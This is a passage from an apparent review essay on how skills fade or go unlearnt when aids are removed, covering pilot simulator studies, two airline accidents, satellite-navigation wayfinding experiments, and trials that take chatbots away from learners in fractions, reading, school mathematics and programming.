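Airline pilots use several aids at once, and any one of them can fail while the others keep working. The autopilot moves the controls, and the autothrottle sets the engine power. The flight director marks on the pilot's display where to point the aircraft. The flight management computer follows a programmed route from one waypoint to the next, and a map display shows the aircraft's position along it. A pilot flying on "raw data" uses neither the autopilot nor the flight director and works from basic instruments such as the altimeter.

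Flight simulators suit withdrawal tests because researchers can give every pilot the same flight in the same weather and switch off one aid at a time. But researchers rarely know how well those pilots flew before they had automation. Most studies therefore compare groups of pilots, or the same pilots with different aids switched on, and can't measure how much skill any pilot has lost.

### Sixteen pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator

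In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 pilots who flew the 747-400 for US airlines and had nearly 18,000 flying hours each on average. All had practised raw-data flying a great deal in early training, but only two said they still practised it even sometimes.

Each pilot flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach, which is the climb away from the runway after a crew abandons a landing. The researchers counted an error if the pilot strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed or 300 feet from the assigned altitude, or if the needle showing her position relative to the course reached the end of its scale. These are the combined errors in course, speed and altitude:

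| Phase | Autopilot on | By hand, with flight director | By hand, on raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 5 of 144 (3%) | 16 of 144 (11%) | 13 of 144 (9%) |
| Approach | Not tested | 0 of 128 (0%) | 6 of 128 (5%) |
| Missed approach | Not tested | 3 of 64 (5%) | 15 of 64 (23%) |

Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft was mostly intact. This is fair for the arrival and the approach, where none of the differences was significant. It is too generous for the missed approach, which is a busy phase of flight. Pilots missed 12 of 32 speed assignments on raw data and only 2 of 32 with the flight director. (The text of the paper has these two conditions the wrong way round, and Werfelman (2015), in *Use It or Lose It*, repeats the mistake. The reported odds ratio of 9 settles the matter, since (12/20) ÷ (2/30) = 9.)

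The researchers then switched off the flight management computer, which also removed the map. The pilots had to navigate by radio beacon, which none of them had practised recently.

| Navigation task | Errors |
|---|---|
| Tune the beacon | 1 of 16 (6%) |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 (6%) |
| Keep to assigned altitudes | 5 of 32 (16%) |
| Keep to assigned speeds | 0 of 32 (0%) |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 (25%) |
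| Identify the missed approach point | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 (19%) |
| Fly the missed approach heading | 6 of 16 (38%) |

Only one pilot completed this part of the test without any of these errors. Nearly all the pilots could still work the beacon equipment, so they had not forgotten the basic procedure. They went wrong when they had to keep checking the chart, work out where they were, and decide what to do next. Four pilots read a descent on the chart and said it aloud, but failed to start it.

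### Why the contrast is less certain than it looks

The pilots made errors on 17% of the navigation tasks and 10% of the raw-data flying tasks. These percentages are hard to compare because they depend on what the researchers counted as an error. Flying 11 knots too fast counted, but missing a beacon by nearly 3 nautical miles did not. With a limit of 20 knots, the error rate for raw-data flying would have been lower. The difference in how serious the errors were is more convincing, since descending below the minimum altitude can kill everyone on board.

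The study also had no baseline, so navigating by beacon without a map may always have been harder than holding a speed, even for pilots who did it every day. Casner and colleagues partly make up for this by citing a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to proficiency, kept them from flying for four months, and then tested them again. The pilots kept their hand-eye skills well but had forgotten a significant amount of procedure. However, they had stopped flying altogether, whereas the 747 pilots had averaged 623 hours in the previous year and had supervised the automation throughout.

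In the last part of the test, the researchers introduced three instrument faults. They had secretly disabled the system that normally warns the crew of such failures.

| Fault | Mentioned a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow altimeter | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their assigned altitude |
| Wrong heading on the pilot's display | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their assigned heading |
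| Every airspeed reading wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% came close to a stall |

Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many handled it badly. All five who failed to check the other altimeters drifted off their altitude. Pilots who said they sometimes practised handling puzzling readings at their airline did no better than the rest.

The pilots thought the warning system was still on and may have left some of the checking to it, so this part was not quite a withdrawal test. The navigation errors are better evidence of unaided ability, since the pilots knew they had no computer to rely on.

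### Wandering thoughts

About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. With the autopilot on, they were thinking about something else 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew by hand on raw data. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (r = 0.56). The researchers suspect that these pilots had stopped following the computer's progress on ordinary flights and lost their navigation skill as a result.

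This is plausible, and it would mean that pilots can preserve a skill by paying attention while a machine does the task. But with 16 pilots, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.09 to 0.83. The researchers also measured wandering thoughts and errors in the same session, so a pilot who was tired or bored that day might have had more of both without having lost any skill over the years.

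Hansman, commenting on the study for Inside Science, called 16 pilots a reasonable number because realistic simulator experiments are expensive. That is a good reason to accept a small study as a start, but it doesn't make the estimates more precise.

### Recent practice and precise control

In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 pilots, enough to look for smaller differences in hand flying. The airline's roster department chose the pilots at random rather than relying on volunteers, who might be unusually confident. Half of the groups flew short-haul routes in the Airbus A320, and half flew long-haul routes in the larger A340.

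| Group | Pilots | Average flying hours | Landings in past 30 days | Years since flight school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 3,438 | 16.1 | 5.8 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 11,276 | 16.6 | 18.1 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 7,204 | 2.4 | 12.2 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 14,969 | 3.5 | 24.4 |

In the simulator, the autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before landing, in gusty wind and low cloud. The pilots had to fly to the runway by hand, following one radio beam for left-right guidance (the localizer) and another for up-down guidance (the glide slope). Long-haul pilots strayed further from the beams, and fleet type predicted accuracy better than anything else the researchers measured. They concluded that recent practice matters more than total flying hours or time since flight school.

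This design is useful because it tests two explanations for the short-haul fleet's advantage, and the results in the table fit neither. If accuracy depended mainly on total experience, the long-haul captains should have been the best. If it depended mainly on time since flight school, the long-haul first officers should have beaten the short-haul captains, who had left school about six years before them.

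Still, every long-haul pilot flew one type of aircraft and every short-haul pilot flew another, so the aircraft may account for part of any difference between the groups. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues point out in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* that the A340 is over four times as heavy as the A320. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, which reduces the problem but may not remove it. Haslbeck and Hoermann suggest that airlines let long-haul pilots fly short-haul routes as well. An airline that chose these pilots by lottery and tested everyone before and after would have a much better experiment.

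Both fleets had autopilots, but they differed in how often their pilots landed. Long-haul pilots make few landings because their flights are long, so they would get little practice even if they flew every landing by hand. The study is therefore evidence about disuse, although the paper's subtitle names automation as the cause. Automation could cause the same loss of skill in short-haul pilots if they let it fly nearly all their approaches, but the researchers didn't test that.

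The smaller study by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues shows more clearly how much the difference matters. It compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers, probably including many of the same pilots as the larger study. Seven captains and two first officers broke the limits for a licensing test. With numbers this small, chance could explain the difference in failures (p is about 0.07 by an exact test), but it is unlikely to explain the difference in average accuracy, because the captains' deviations from both beams were more than twice as large.

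### Missing the path or tolerating small errors

A pilot can be inaccurate without having lost the ability to be accurate. In a later analysis of the 126 pilots, Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, split each pilot's deviation into a constant part and a variable part:

overall error² = average deviation² + standard deviation²

Suppose one pilot flies smoothly but leaves a small error uncorrected, staying about 0.3 units to the left of the path with a standard deviation of 0.1. Another works harder to correct errors and weaves across the path, with an average deviation of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Both have an overall error of about 0.32.

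On the glide slope, short-haul pilots used the busier strategy 78% of the time and long-haul pilots 57%. Some of the long-haul pilots' inaccuracy may come from tolerating small deviations, which would reflect lower effort more than lost skill. However, the researchers had told everyone to fly as accurately as possible, and they think pilots follow these strategies with little conscious control. A heavier aircraft also tends to fly a smoother path whatever the pilot does.

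### What pilots believed about their own skill

In *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010), 30 American airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres on raw data without a briefing. A check pilot graded each manoeuvre from 1 to 5, with 4 as the standard for an airline transport licence. Average grades ranged from below 2.4 for holding (flying a racetrack pattern while waiting for clearance) to 3.2 for take-off.

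The licensing standard is a rough baseline for this study, because all of the pilots must once have met it. But these pilots had no chance to prepare, as candidates for a licensing test do. Surprise may explain part of the shortfall, and a few hours of practice might have removed much of it.

Gillen concludes that the pilots had a false sense of confidence. None disagreed that they could fly a take-off, an engine failure, an instrument approach and a missed approach on raw data. However, 47% agreed only "somewhat", and 79% agreed that their basic instrument skills had declined. They seem to have known that they were getting worse but underestimated how much. This is less alarming than the unnoticed decay that Macnamara and colleagues feared, and pilots may notice decline more easily than surgeons because they can feel the difference when they switch the autopilot off.

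Gillen also compared 12 pilots of large, mostly long-haul aircraft with 18 pilots of smaller aircraft. He found no significant difference, although the pilots of smaller aircraft made far more landings. This does not fit the later result from the 126 pilots. Gillen's groups were small, and a five-point grade is much coarser than a simulator's record of every deviation, so he could easily have missed a difference in precision.

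### Tests with a baseline, and tests of time away

In aviation, the closest thing to a proper withdrawal test is in flight planning. In *Evaluation of Cognitive Skill Degradation in Flight Planning* (Volz and Dorneich, 2020), all participants first planned a flight by hand. Over the next three sessions, one group kept planning by hand, one used automation, and one alternated. Everyone then planned by hand again, and the group that had used only automation had declined the most. *An Evaluation of Cognitive Skill Degradation in Information Automation* (Volz, Yang and colleagues) describes the same design, with random assignment and two weeks between sessions, or about eight weeks from first to last.

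This design has the baseline and the control group that the simulator studies lack. It can't separate the effect of using automation from the effect of not practising, because the automation group used automation and also didn't practise. Comparing the automation group with a fourth group that did no planning between the first and last sessions would show whether watching a machine plan preserves some skill, as Casner and colleagues hoped.

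A newer study for the American aviation regulator shows what pilots forget when they stop flying completely. Lubold, Finseth and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Skill Degradation*, compared eight current pilots with eight who had not flown for 6 to 12 months and eight who had not flown for 12 to 24 months. All 24 flew from Phoenix to Los Angeles in a simulator. Eleven of the 16 who had stopped flying were tested again five months later.

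Pilots who had been away still remembered the terrain around Phoenix, the traffic at Los Angeles, and the standard profile for each phase of flight. They had more trouble collecting information, combining it and making estimates. In the second test, some refused a request from air traffic control that they had accepted the first time, because they did not want to do the arithmetic. Of the five who accepted, three got the required rate of climb wrong.

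They also forgot how to operate the automation. The pilots who had been away longest were more likely to select the wrong autopilot mode, and several struggled to find the right page in the flight management computer. Using the aid is therefore also a skill that fades, and a returning pilot may at first do worse with it than she used to.

Half of the 24 pilots programmed a holding pattern incorrectly, and the current pilots did no better than the others, so this weakness did not come from time away. If the researchers had tested only the pilots who had been away, they might have blamed the absence. The other findings are also tentative, because each group had only eight pilots and the analysis was mainly qualitative.

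The pandemic produced a similar break on a much larger scale. In *What can we learn from severity index on flight data monitoring?* (2023), Li, Nichanian and colleagues examined 123,140 flights by one airline between June 2019 and May 2021, when flights fell by about 70%. Recorded safety events became more severe when the pandemic began, but the trend did not continue in the next stage. They credit the resilience of the pilots and of the airline's safety management. The data can't show how much each contributed, and the pilots who kept flying may have been those in better practice.

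### Two accidents as unplanned withdrawals

Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues name Air France 447 and Asiana 214 as prominent disasters that indicate a lack of manual flying skill. Both crews lost part of their automation without planning to. The official reports show how serious the consequences can be, but they also describe several other causes.

Air France 447 was an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009. According to the 2012 final report by France's accident investigators, the BEA, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot and autothrottle disconnected. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, the aircraft climbed and stalled, and the crew never recovered from the stall. All 228 people on board died.

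The airspeed readings came back within about a minute, and the aircraft could still fly. A crew that kept pitch and power near their previous settings would probably have survived. But the BEA found that the copilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude or in dealing with unreliable airspeed there, so they may never have learned the skill they needed, rather than lost it through deskilling. The crew were also surprised, and had to deal with confusing warnings and flight director bars that disappeared and came back.

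Casner's third instrument fault was of the same kind, and nearly all of his pilots came close to a stall. When the control column first shook to warn them, 14 of the 16 lowered the nose, the opposite of what the Air France pilot did for most of his final minutes. Only five of them added power, and eight pilots had between 4 and 13 such warnings before they solved the problem. The simulator result suggests that many experienced pilots find this emergency difficult, so one crew's failure doesn't show that their skills had declined.

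Asiana 214, a Boeing 777, struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco on 6 July 2013, and three of the 307 people on board died. In its 2014 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the pilot had unintentionally put the autothrottle into a mode in which it no longer controlled airspeed. The crew thought the autothrottle was still controlling airspeed and did not notice in time that the aircraft was getting too slow and too low.

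The NTSB thought more hand flying would probably have helped the pilot, and noted that the airline encouraged full use of automation. It also blamed poor monitoring, a late decision to abandon the landing, and the complexity of the automatic systems and their documentation. The pilot was still training on the 777. One flight isn't enough to tell what he would have done if his past use of automation had been different.

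Accidents are also a selected sample. Other Airbus crews had lost their airspeed readings to icing and flown on safely. Gillen mentions two serious instrument failures in ten years at an airline in his study, and both crews landed without harm. To estimate how often pilots fail after losing an aid, investigators must also count the uneventful cases. The accidents can still justify looking for lost skill. Massy-Beresford and Broderick report in *ICAO Study* that a working group of the UN's aviation agency has found many pilots too reliant on automation.

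### Learning a route with satellite navigation

A driver who has followed spoken directions across a city may be unable to repeat the trip without them. She never knew the route, so any difference between her and someone who used a map comes from what she didn't learn on the trip. To find out whether years of such trips also make her worse at finding her way in general, researchers have to test her somewhere that is new to everyone.

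In *Computer-assisted navigation and the acquisition of route and survey knowledge*, Münzer, Zimmer and colleagues (2006) had people find their way through a zoo with either a handheld navigation system or maps. They then tested participants' route knowledge (which way to turn at each junction) and survey knowledge (how the places lie in relation to one another). People who had used the system remembered the route fairly well but had a poor grasp of the layout. The map users remembered the route almost perfectly and knew the layout better.

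The researchers' explanation is that the map users had to match the map to what they saw and keep the next stretch in mind, while those using the system only had to follow instructions. This explanation resembles the guidance hypothesis, although the system users, like the bus passenger, still learnt something about the route.

For *Wayfinding with a GPS-based mobile navigation system* (2008), Ishikawa, Fujiwara and colleagues had people walk six routes in a Japanese city. Some used satellite navigation on a mobile device, some used paper maps, and some had first walked each route with a guide. The satellite navigation group walked further and stopped more often than either other group. Compared with the guided group, they also walked more slowly, made larger errors in judging direction, and drew less accurate sketch maps.

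Here the aid did not help people even while they were using it. The devices of 2008 had small screens and were unfamiliar to most people, so a modern phone would surely do better during the walk. The sketch-map comparison is also uneven, because the people with a guide had already walked each route once. The zoo experiment is better evidence of missed learning, since both groups were finding their way for the first time.

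Part of the problem may be where people look. Hejtmánek, Oravcová and colleagues (2018), in *Spatial knowledge impairment after GPS guided navigation*, tracked people's eyes in a virtual town and found that those who looked at the navigation aid for longer learnt less about the town. This doesn't prove that looking at the aid caused the poor learning, because people who were struggling may have looked at it more. The missed learning also depends partly on how an aid gives directions. Gramann, Hoepner and Karrer-Gauss (2017), in *Modified navigation instructions for spatial navigation assistance systems lead to incidental spatial learning*, varied the instructions in a driving simulator and found that people learnt more about their surroundings when the instructions included information about landmarks.

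### Whether habitual use weakens wayfinding itself

Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, studied the more general ability to find the way without GPS. They asked 50 regular drivers how much they had used GPS in their lives, then tested them in virtual environments without it. The heavier users were worse at remembering landmarks and forming a mental map. The environments were new to everyone, so unfamiliarity with a particular route can't explain the result.

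People with poor spatial memory may choose to use satellite navigation more. Self-selection of this kind, which also appeared in the fraction experiments, could produce the whole correlation even if satellite navigation harms nobody.

Dahmani and Bohbot offer two arguments against this. First, the heavier users did not report a worse sense of direction, which suggests that they hadn't turned to the aid because they felt lost without it. Second, among the 13 drivers retested three years later, those who had used satellite navigation more in the meantime showed a steeper decline in spatial memory.

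The first argument is weak because people's ratings of their own sense of direction are only a rough guide to their ability. Evidence from other samples also goes against it. *GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis, found that people who use satellite navigation more tend to rate their sense of direction lower and to know less about their surroundings. *How anxiety and growth mindset are linked to navigation ability* (He and Hegarty, 2020) found that people who are more anxious about getting lost depend more on satellite navigation. Some people therefore probably do use the aid because they find navigation difficult.

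The follow-up is better evidence because it measures change in the same people, but it has only 13 participants. In a sample that small, a correlation has to exceed about 0.55 to reach significance, so significant results tend to overestimate the true correlation. If the true correlation is small, only samples that happen to show a large one will reach significance.

The follow-up also can't show which change came first. A driver whose memory began to decline in the first year might have relied on the aid more in the second and third. With a larger sample, researchers could fit two equations, where M is spatial memory, G is use of satellite navigation, and 1 and 2 are the first and second tests:

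M2 = a + b × M1 + c × G1

G2 = d + e × G1 + f × M1

A negative c would mean that heavy users later lose more memory than light users who started at the same level. A negative f would mean that people with poor memory later increase their use. Both could be negative, in which case a small weakness might grow as people practised less. Something else, such as a move to a new city or the start of an illness, could still cause both heavier use and memory loss.

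There is good evidence that guided travellers learn less about the places they pass through, but only suggestive evidence that they become worse at finding their way in general. Only random assignment would settle the second question. Researchers could ask a randomly chosen half of a group of regular users to drive without satellite navigation for six months, except in emergencies, and then test everyone in a town that none of them knew.

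### Which skills lasted

Without a map display, the 747 pilots could still control the aircraft and tune the equipment, but many did not know exactly where they were or what should come next. The people in the zoo remembered turns better than they understood the layout. Both groups were weakest at maintaining an overall picture of where things were, which the aid had been keeping up to date for them.

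The causes may differ, because the pilots had once been able to navigate without a map display, while the people in the zoo were seeing the paths for the first time. The pilots' pattern fits the meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, in which people lost more skill on cognitive tasks than on physical ones. But the pilots in Lubold's study did not lose all cognitive skills equally. They kept their knowledge of familiar airports and standard profiles, and had more trouble with estimates they had to work out afresh.

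Physical control did not last perfectly either. Casner's pilots mostly stayed within fairly wide limits, while Haslbeck and Hoermann measured every deviation and found less precision in pilots who seldom landed. Both results can be true if a well-practised skill loses accuracy but remains good enough for an ordinary flight, with the loss showing up only in a gusty crosswind or a hurried missed approach. Casner and colleagues attribute the survival of the hand-flying skills they tested to pilots' mastery of them in early training. If airlines cut that training, the next generation of pilots may have much less skill to retain.

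## Experiments that take away chatbots and decision-support tools

The doctors, pilots and drivers in the earlier studies had mostly used their aids for months or years, but few of those studies had a control group. In chatbot experiments, researchers can usually assign hundreds of people at random to work with or without a chatbot, then take it away and give everyone the same test. But most participants use the chatbot for less than an hour, on a task that hardly matters to them, and take the test straight afterwards. That is too little time to forget a long-held skill, so if chatbot users score lower, it is more likely because they learned less while using it, made less effort, or were disrupted by losing it.

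### Fractions and reading without GPT-5

Liu, Christian and colleagues used GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, as the chatbot in their two fraction experiments. Participants could get the solution to a problem by typing "answer?". They had the chatbot for only 10 to 15 minutes before the three final problems. They had been told in the instructions that ChatGPT would be unavailable for some problems, but not when they would lose access.

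A third experiment used the same chatbot for reading comprehension. Participants read two short texts that disagreed, for instance about whether photo essays count as journalism, and chose how the writer of one would respond to the other. They practised on five questions before the final three.

| Experiment | People analysed | Final problems solved (AI group / controls) | Final problems skipped (AI group / controls) |
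|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

All the differences in solve rate are statistically significant. Uneven exclusions probably inflated the difference in the first experiment. In the second, the difference remained among people who had solved all three pretest problems (78% against 85%).

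The researchers treat the skip rate as a measure of persistence. A wrong answer carried no penalty, so someone who skipped a problem had chosen not to try. In the reading experiment, an answer given within five seconds also counted as a skip. But the skip rate also depends on ability, since people have more reason to skip a problem they can't do. Participants earned a flat fee of about three dollars, so skipping also let them finish sooner for the same money.

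The AI group skipped significantly more often in the first fraction experiment and in the reading experiment, but not in the second fraction experiment (p = 0.24). That result is consistent with both no effect on persistence and an effect almost as large as in the first experiment.

A skipped fraction problem counts as wrong, so extra skipping lowers the solve rate, but it can't explain the whole difference between the groups. In the first experiment, the AI group solved 71% of the problems they attempted, and the controls solved 83%. In the second experiment, the figures were 79% and 83%. The AI group may also have put less effort into the problems they attempted, which the skip rate doesn't measure.

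Two details of the design may have widened the gap. In the second experiment, the researchers encouraged the controls, but not the AI group, to use pen and paper and to take their time. The controls were therefore more likely to have paper in front of them for the final problems, which helps with fractions. In both fraction experiments, one of the three final problems exactly repeated a practice problem. The controls had worked through it themselves, while many people in the AI group had presumably copied the answer.

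### Asking for answers and asking for hints

In the second fraction experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, 27% had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% had not used the chatbot. On the final problems, people who had asked for answers solved 65% and skipped 13%. People who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the controls, and skipped 5%.

These people chose how to use the chatbot, so the split can't show that asking for answers caused the lower scores. On the pretest, before anyone had the chatbot, the answer-seekers solved about 76% of the problems and the hint-seekers about 71%, so the answer-seekers were not obviously worse at fractions to begin with. But a person in a hurry might solve three easy problems properly, then ask for answers, then rush through the harder problems at the end. Her hurry would explain the low score, and she might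 have scored just as badly without the chatbot.

Liu and colleagues suggest that after a few instant answers from a chatbot, people expect problems to take less time, so working one out themselves feels slow. They also think people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they are capable of. Either effect could fade within an hour or build up over years of daily use. The experiments don't show which, because the researchers tested people only once, right after removing the chatbot. Liu and colleagues do cite a randomised trial by Barcaui in which undergraduates' performance remained lower after AI-assisted coursework.

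### A mathematics trial in a Turkish school

To find out whether hints are better than answers, researchers have to decide who gets which. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, a study of nearly a thousand high-school students. Some classes practised with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model. Others used a tutor based on the same model, with correct solutions and common mistakes supplied by teachers and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer. The remaining classes practised with their textbooks and notes.

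The trial consisted of four 90-minute sessions over a semester. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. The practice and the exam both counted towards the students' grades, so the stakes were higher than in the fraction experiments, but the exam still came straight after the practice.

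An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the average scores of the control group and the estimated effect of each chatbot. Added together, they give these results:

| Group | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Tutor that gave hints | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% compared with the control group and lowered exam scores by 17%. The tutor raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores almost unchanged. The 95% interval for the tutor's effect on exam scores runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 2, so any harm was probably small.

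This is a good example of why a large dependence gap proves no loss. Between practice and exam, scores dropped by about 33 points in the tutor group and only about 15 in the plain chatbot group. But the plain chatbot group was the one that had learnt less than the controls. (The gaps are approximate because the practice and exam problems were not identical.)

The researchers think students did badly because they used the chatbot as a "crutch" and did not work through the material. The chatbot also made mistakes. When the researchers asked it for the answer to each practice problem, it was right only 51% of the time. They compared exam problems whose practice versions it usually got right with those it usually got wrong, and concluded that its errors were not the main cause of the students' poor performance.

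The chatbot's errors may explain more of the harm than this suggests. The researchers estimate a loss on the exam of 3.5 points for a problem on which the chatbot never went wrong, and about 5.5 points at its average error rate. Errors might therefore account for about a third of the harm, although all of these estimates are imprecise. Unlike the plain chatbot, the tutor gave hints and had the correct solutions. Testing a third chatbot that had the solutions and gave them to anyone who asked would have separated the two effects.

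The grading may also have encouraged copying, since students could raise their marks by getting answers from the plain chatbot during practice. Schools do grade homework, so the result is still relevant, but students whose practice wasn't graded might have used the chatbot differently.

Students were poor judges of what they had learnt. Those with the plain chatbot did not think they had learnt less or done worse on the exam. Those with the tutor thought they had done significantly better than they would have without it, though their scores were about the same as the controls'.

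### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 people who programmed in Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for writing programs that do several things at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution to either task. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on finding errors, reading code and understanding the main concepts.

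According to InfoQ (2026), people who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others averaged 67%. (The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17.) The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes faster on average, but the difference was not significant. Four of the 26 controls ran out of time on the second task, while everyone in the AI group completed it. The controls therefore learnt more, even though some finished less of the work.

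Nobody knew Trio beforehand, so the result reflects only missed learning. Participants received a flat $150 and were told to work as fast as they could, which may have made delegation more attractive than it would be to someone who expected to use Trio for the next year. They took the quiz the same day, so nobody knows how much either group remembered a month later.

The largest difference was on questions about finding errors. The control group had run into more errors during the tasks and fixed them without help, which probably taught them how to do it. They also said they had learnt more, so programmers without AI may have had a better sense of their progress than the Turkish students did.

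Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of people in the AI group and sorted them by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
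| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people who used the assistant to understand the code averaged about 69%, almost the same as the programmers without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. Again, these people chose how to use the AI, and the better programmers may have been more curious about the concepts. The groups are also small, and the score of 86% comes from only two people.

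In Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the group without AI secretly used it on the first platform, and about 25% did so even after a stricter warning. They then moved to another platform and checked screen recordings. The fraction experiments relied on asking people not to use other AI tools, so some participants in either group may have used them on the final problems. If people who had just lost a chatbot were more likely than the other group to open another one, those experiments understate the effect.

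### When aided scores predict too much

In the puzzle experiment, Wu and colleagues fitted one line for all participants to predict final unaided scores from middle-phase scores. On average, the line's predictions were 0.22 correctly placed objects per minute too high for people who had bought help and 0.15 too low for everyone else.

The two errors reflect a single finding, because the errors above and below one line fitted to everyone have to cancel out. Of two people with the same score in the middle phase, the one who had bought help would on average later place about 0.37 fewer objects per minute, which is about a tenth of the final score of the people who had bought help.

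The stakes in this experiment were small. Each request for help cost 1.5 or 2.7 cents of a bonus that could reach $3.50, but 33 of the 82 people who could buy help never did. The buyers may have been the people who found the puzzles hardest, so the difference of 0.37 does not measure how much the help harmed them.

The price of help is better evidence because it was assigned at random. In the final phase, people who had faced the higher price took 87 seconds per puzzle, while those who had faced the lower price took 112. The lower-price group had asked for help twice as often on average, but this difference was not significant by the usual two-sided test. The higher price may therefore have worked partly by making people think for longer before they asked.

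Wu and colleagues measured the share of time each person spent on a puzzle before asking for help. People with a larger share improved more, but the number of requests by itself did not predict improvement. The interval for the first result only just excludes zero, and people chose how long to wait. Still, the results are a reasonable hint that the first few minutes of trying matter more than the number of requests.

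### Experiments in which people kept or gained ability

In some experiments, people did at least as well after using AI. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022), people made decisions about nutrition with a simulated AI. When it gave them a recommendation and an explanation, they made better decisions but did not learn. The same happened when they made their own choice before seeing the recommendation. But when it gave them only the explanation and they had to work out the decision themselves, they made better decisions and also learnt.

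In a 2025 study by Lira and colleagues, people practised writing cover letters with or without an AI writing tool. A day later, when everyone wrote without help, those who had practised with the tool wrote better letters than those who had practised without it, even though they had put in less effort during practice. People who only saw an AI-written example they could not edit did about as well as those who had used the tool. This is the hardest result to reconcile with the idea that people learn only by struggling.

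*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* also reports a gain. In that experiment, 274 people studied one of four mathematical topics with help written by ChatGPT, with help written by human tutors, or without help. Scores rose by 17% with ChatGPT's help and by 1.85% without help. The rise with human help was not significant, but it also did not differ significantly from the rise with ChatGPT's help, so the experiment doesn't show that ChatGPT was the better tutor.

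This result differs from the one in Turkey partly because the comparison groups were different. Here, the people who got no help had nothing to consult, while the Turkish controls had their textbooks and notes. An aid that looks excellent compared with no help might add nothing for a student with a good textbook.

In *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026), students worked through six tasks with AI teammates instructed to behave naturally while challenging the students to use particular skills. A randomised trial found a significant improvement in the course outcome, although the researchers call their results preliminary. Because the AI was part of the exercise, the students had less opportunity to hand the exercise over to it.

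Evidence on calculators, an older aid that people used for much longer than ten minutes, is also encouraging. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They add that a student using a calculator still has to work out which calculation to do, while a chatbot can do that as well. They regard the argument that chatbots will therefore be more harmful as a hypothesis with limited evidence.

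### What separates the harmful help from the useful

These experiments suggest that answers may harm learning and that hints may not. The Turkish trial gives the best support for this, because it randomly assigned which students got hints. The fraction and programming experiments fit the same pattern. The hints in the Turkish trial prevented a loss but did not improve exam performance, even though students had much higher scores while they were practising.

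The cover letters show that a complete answer can sometimes teach. Whether it does may depend on what the answer contains. A student who asks for (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5 and reads "11/20" learns almost nothing she can use on the next problem. A job applicant who reads a good cover letter sees how to open it, how to describe her experience and what to leave out, and can do the same in her next letter. A worked solution to a fraction problem is more like the letter, because it shows the method.

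The chatbot in the fraction experiments could have explained its method too, so what people ask for also matters. Two programmers who had the assistant write their code and then questioned it until they understood did very well, while four who only had it write the code did badly. The two groups' code may have looked much the same. With so few people this is only an illustration, but it suggests that a company can't tell from finished work whether its staff are learning.

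The evidence is mixed on whether asking people to try before they see advice helps them learn. In the puzzle experiment, people who spent more time working alone improved more. In the nutrition experiments, people who chose first and then saw the recommendation did not learn. Someone who has already chosen may just check whether the AI agrees and ignore the explanation. Withholding the recommendation worked better, presumably because people then had to use the explanation to reach a decision.

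This may also reconcile the nutrition and cover-letter results. In both cases, people learnt when the AI gave them material they still had to apply. The explanation did not name the healthier meal, and a letter written for one job would not fit the next. These experiments were not designed to test this idea, and they differ in many other ways. A direct test would give everyone the same task and randomly assign them to get an answer, a worked solution to the same problem, a worked solution to a similar problem, or nothing.

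Wu and colleagues cite a chess study with broadly similar results, in which Poulidis and colleagues found that the effects of AI help depended on whether it told players which move to make or only directed their attention.

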